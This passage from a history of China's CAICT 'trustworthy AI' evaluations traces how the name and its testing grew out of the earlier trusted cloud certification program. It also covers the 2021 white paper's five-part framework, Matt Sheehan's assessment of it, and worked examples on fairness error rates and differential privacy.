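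The language of security continued through 2019. On 31 May the AIIA published a draft self-discipline pledge for the AI industry. New America's *Translation* (2019) highlights the pledge's use of the phrase 安全可控 (secure and controllable). In August CAICT's security institute issued a white paper on data security in AI, *人工智能数据安全白皮书* (2019).

### When the evaluations got their name

Some accounts date CAICT's trustworthy AI evaluations to about 2019. But Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, wrote in MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021) that CAICT launched its first official "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" program in April 2021 and called on Chinese companies to submit products for testing. The two dates are largely compatible if the testing began before it was given that name.

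The testing began before it was called trustworthy AI. In her June 2019 slides, Shirly Zhang lists AIIA standards for grading the intelligence of smart speakers, comparing AI chips, and evaluating speech synthesis, machine translation and face-recognition gates, but she does not use the term for any of them.

The name appears ten months later in CAICT's catalogue of services, *新基建产品手册* (April 2020), which lists three systems that CAICT had set up for evaluating AI: Benchmark, 可信AI and intelligence grading. Benchmark tests measured how well hardware and software ran neural networks. CAICT graded smart speakers and face-recognition cameras for intelligence, and reserved 可信 evaluation for products such as Chinese speech synthesis and platforms for training deep learning models.

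Shirly Zhang's 2019 list included both speech synthesis and deep learning platforms. CAICT therefore seems to have given a new name to tests it was already running or preparing, between June 2019 and April 2020. The name could be older, since her slides were short, in English and meant for a conference in Denmark, and may have left out a label already in use in Chinese. The catalogue also mentions more than a hundred evaluations for companies including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, but this total covers all three systems.

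According to CAICT's general white paper on AI, *人工智能白皮书* (2022), the AIIA published a practical guide to trustworthy AI that same year, 2020, and, under the new name, its first evaluation results for commercial systems. The results covered 16 systems from 11 companies.

April 2021 is therefore too late for either the name or the first tests. Sheehan may have meant something narrower, such as the first open call that CAICT issued itself rather than through the alliance. CAICT's launch notice, which would show what was new, was not found. Testing began in 2019. The name may also date from then, but the earliest document found that uses it is the catalogue of April 2020.

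### Trusted cloud

CAICT had been selling evaluations under a 可信 name for years by then. In May 2013, CAICT, then called the ministry's telecommunications research institute, formed a working group on "trusted cloud services" (可信云服务) with China's three big telecom operators, internet companies and equipment makers. Customers were nervous about moving their data to other companies' computers. After six months the group had a standard with 16 items on what a provider should promise, and the first ten qualified providers were announced on 17 January 2014, according to Forrester's *Government-Certified Public Cloud Providers Can Ease Cloud Concerns In China*.

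Formal certificates came that July. Huanqiu's *2014可信云服务大会在京召开 披露首批认证名单* (2014) reports that 35 services from 19 providers passed, out of 54 whose providers had applied or enquired. Each certificate lasted a year, during which the organisers monitored the service's availability and performance.

可信 had a fairly exact meaning here, because a provider's performance could be checked against the promises in its contract. For example, if a provider promises that its servers will be available 99.95% of the time, they can be down for at most 21.6 minutes in a 30-day month (43,200 minutes × 0.0005). If the monitor records an hour of downtime, the provider has broken its promise.

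The label was useful to the state as well as to customers. Gao (2014) reported in *Certificate clears way for cloud service providers* that the ministry said it would keep updating the list to make sure services met safety and performance requirements. Wang Lida, head of the central government's procurement centre, said at the July conference that the certificates removed the biggest obstacle to the spread of cloud services. His office had worked with CAICT on the rules for government purchases of these services. By August 2018 the program had reached its tenth batch of services, according to 天翼云 (2018), China Telecom's cloud business.

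CAICT and its partners used the word again in April 2018, when they set up the Trusted Blockchain Initiatives, which had their own standards and a testing tool called TrustedBench. By the time 可信AI appeared in the catalogue, CAICT had already used the adjective for two other lines of testing.

Trusted Cloud Service is a second possible source of the name, besides He Jifeng's proposal. Shirly Zhang made the connection herself in her slide on AI standards, which includes the line "6 Years of Trusted Cloud Service", followed by the aims of building trust among consumers and showing the power of vendors. Her institute, which was responsible for cloud computing, was presenting AI evaluation as the next product of a kind it knew how to run. Neither her slides nor the catalogue's pages on AI mention He.

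The precedent does not show who chose the name or why. Someone at CAICT could have heard of He's idea and liked it partly because it fitted the existing brand. But CAICT could easily have come up with the name 可信AI without him.

### The white paper of July 2021

CAICT released its *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, co-written with JD Explore Academy, during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. At the conference, the academy's director, Tao Dacheng, named four marks of reliable AI: stability, explainability, privacy protection and fairness (He Wei, 2021, *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for*). Tao said the first task was to find ways to measure them. His list left out accountability and value alignment, which were on JD's earlier list of six and are harder to measure.

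The white paper's framework is broader than Tao's four marks. It has five characteristics of trustworthiness:

- reliable and controllable
- transparent and explainable
- data protection
- clear responsibility
- diversity and inclusiveness

Tao's marks fit under four of these. They leave out responsibility, the one that testing an algorithm cannot settle. An English version of the framework in Wang's *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (2023) calls the second characteristic "transparent and releasable". The table of initiatives by Long and colleagues has nearly the same mistranslation, which makes it more likely that their entry on S36 came from CAICT too.

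Below the characteristics, the framework sets out what companies and the industry should do to put them into practice. For companies, this covers every stage of a product's life. When planning a product, the company decides, for example, how a person can take over from the system. During development, it tests the system's security, fairness and resistance to interference, and keeps records of the training. Once the system is in use, the company monitors it, gives users a way to complain and arranges compensation for harm. Management and company culture are meant to support this work.

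The industry's part consists of standards, assessment and assurance, and it looks much like the trusted cloud program applied to AI. Standards define what to check, and an outside body does the assessment. Assurance deals with the harm that remains, and one form CAICT recommends is commercial insurance for AI. All three already existed for cloud services. 天翼云 mentions cloud insurance alongside the trusted cloud evaluations, and CAICT offered to evaluate cloud insurance in its 2020 catalogue.

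### From a quality to a method

The white paper gives "trustworthy AI" two meanings. Its account of He's proposal uses the term for AI technology with trustworthy qualities, while its framework uses it for a way of working. *人工智能白皮书* summarizes the second meaning as a set of methods for carrying out the requirements of AI governance, and calls it a bridge between governance and industry. It says the term has expanded from describing the state of a technology, product or service to covering everything involved in building one that people can trust, including a company's internal management.

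CAICT had a practical reason for the change. By 2021 governments and companies had published many principles for AI, but few were specific enough for engineers to act on. In his slides of March 2023, Wang complains that it is hard to get programmers to solve ethical problems. He also reports that some scholars think companies shelve their principles and use them as "moral whitewashing". A list of tasks for each stage of a product's life at least makes it possible to check whether a company has done them.

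If trustworthiness is a quality of the technology, an evaluator tests an office face-recognition gate by trying to make it fail in a laboratory. Strangers walk up to the gate, some wearing glasses printed with a pattern designed to confuse the network. The security company RealAI reportedly used such glasses to unlock 19 phones.

The evaluator also checks whether the gate wrongly refuses some groups more often than others. Suppose employees make 10,000 attempts to enter and the gate refuses 200 of them, an error rate of 2%. If one group made 7,500 of the attempts and was refused 75 times, while another made 2,500 and was refused 125 times, their error rates are 1% and 5%. The overall rate does not show this fivefold difference.

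If trustworthiness is a method, the evaluator does all this and then visits the company. There the evaluator checks whether anyone measured the two error rates before the gate went on sale, who can open it by hand when it fails, whether employees know what happens to their pictures, and whether the company has records an investigator could use to find out who was responsible for a mistake. Wang gives the example of some face-recognition apps that photographed the user's whole body to collect more data, without saying so. Experts advised people to get dressed before using them. A laboratory test could easily miss this, because the extra picture doesn't affect whether the system recognises the face.

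The visit also has a weakness, because a company might pass on its paperwork, and good records are much easier to produce than a good gate. The framework includes product tests as one stage of the method to prevent this, but that works only if assessors give them enough weight. The results published in 2020 were for systems. By 2022 the AIIA was also drafting a guide to how companies should manage the research and development of trustworthy AI, so it was starting to focus more on companies.

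The companies that know computer vision technology best help write the AIIA's tests for it, and they also sell it. Shirly Zhang lists companies such as Hikvision, Dahua, Yitu and CloudWalk as the contributors to the AIIA's computer vision standards, which include the one for face-recognition gates.

### Sheehan's assessment

Sheehan thought it was important in itself that the white paper was published. The paper went into more technical detail than some of its Chinese predecessors, and because CAICT often speaks for its ministry, he read the paper for clues to the government's thinking. He found little in the framework that was specific to China. He wrote that the five characteristics match a list from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and are close to the OECD's principles. The white paper also surveys dozens of foreign initiatives, from White House orders to projects at IBM. Sheehan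 took this as a sign that debates abroad about privacy and safety reach Chinese policymakers, even when direct criticism does not.

The match with Deloitte is only weak evidence that CAICT took its five values from there, since most such lists name the same few values. But the preface supports his general point, because CAICT says there that it starts from the global consensus on AI governance and asks how to put it into practice.

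Sheehan considered the emphasis on testing one of the white paper's most promising proposals. The ImageNet contest had both measured and driven progress in image recognition, and he hoped shared tests could do the same for explainability or robustness. He expected the first evaluations to be crude, because the concepts were so hard to define, but to improve with time.

He was probably right about the early tests, though some of the concepts were much less slippery than others. For privacy there was already an exact measure. The white paper recommends differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to a calculation so that its result reveals very little about any one person. Its guarantee can be written as

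P(result with your record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your record)

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. The smaller ε is, the better the protection. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so a result that had a 20% chance of appearing without your record has at most about a 22.1% chance with it. An evaluator can ask a company for its ε and check the proof behind it.

Explainability had nothing comparable. In 2022, *人工智能白皮书* still described the methods for it as at an early stage. It added that the requirements can conflict, so that work on one alone may damage another. For example, the noise that differential privacy adds to protect individuals can make a system less accurate, often most of all for small groups. An evaluator who scored privacy and fairness separately would record a gain in privacy and a loss in fairness, and would still have to decide whether the product had become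 more trustworthy.

CAICT still runs evaluations under the name 可信AI, but it is unclear whether it still credits He Jifeng with the idea. Searches found no history of the term published by CAICT in 2025 or 2026. In April 2022, *人工智能白皮书* already credited only "academia" (学术界) with first proposing trustworthy AI, and Wang did not mention He when presenting the framework for CAICT in March 2023.
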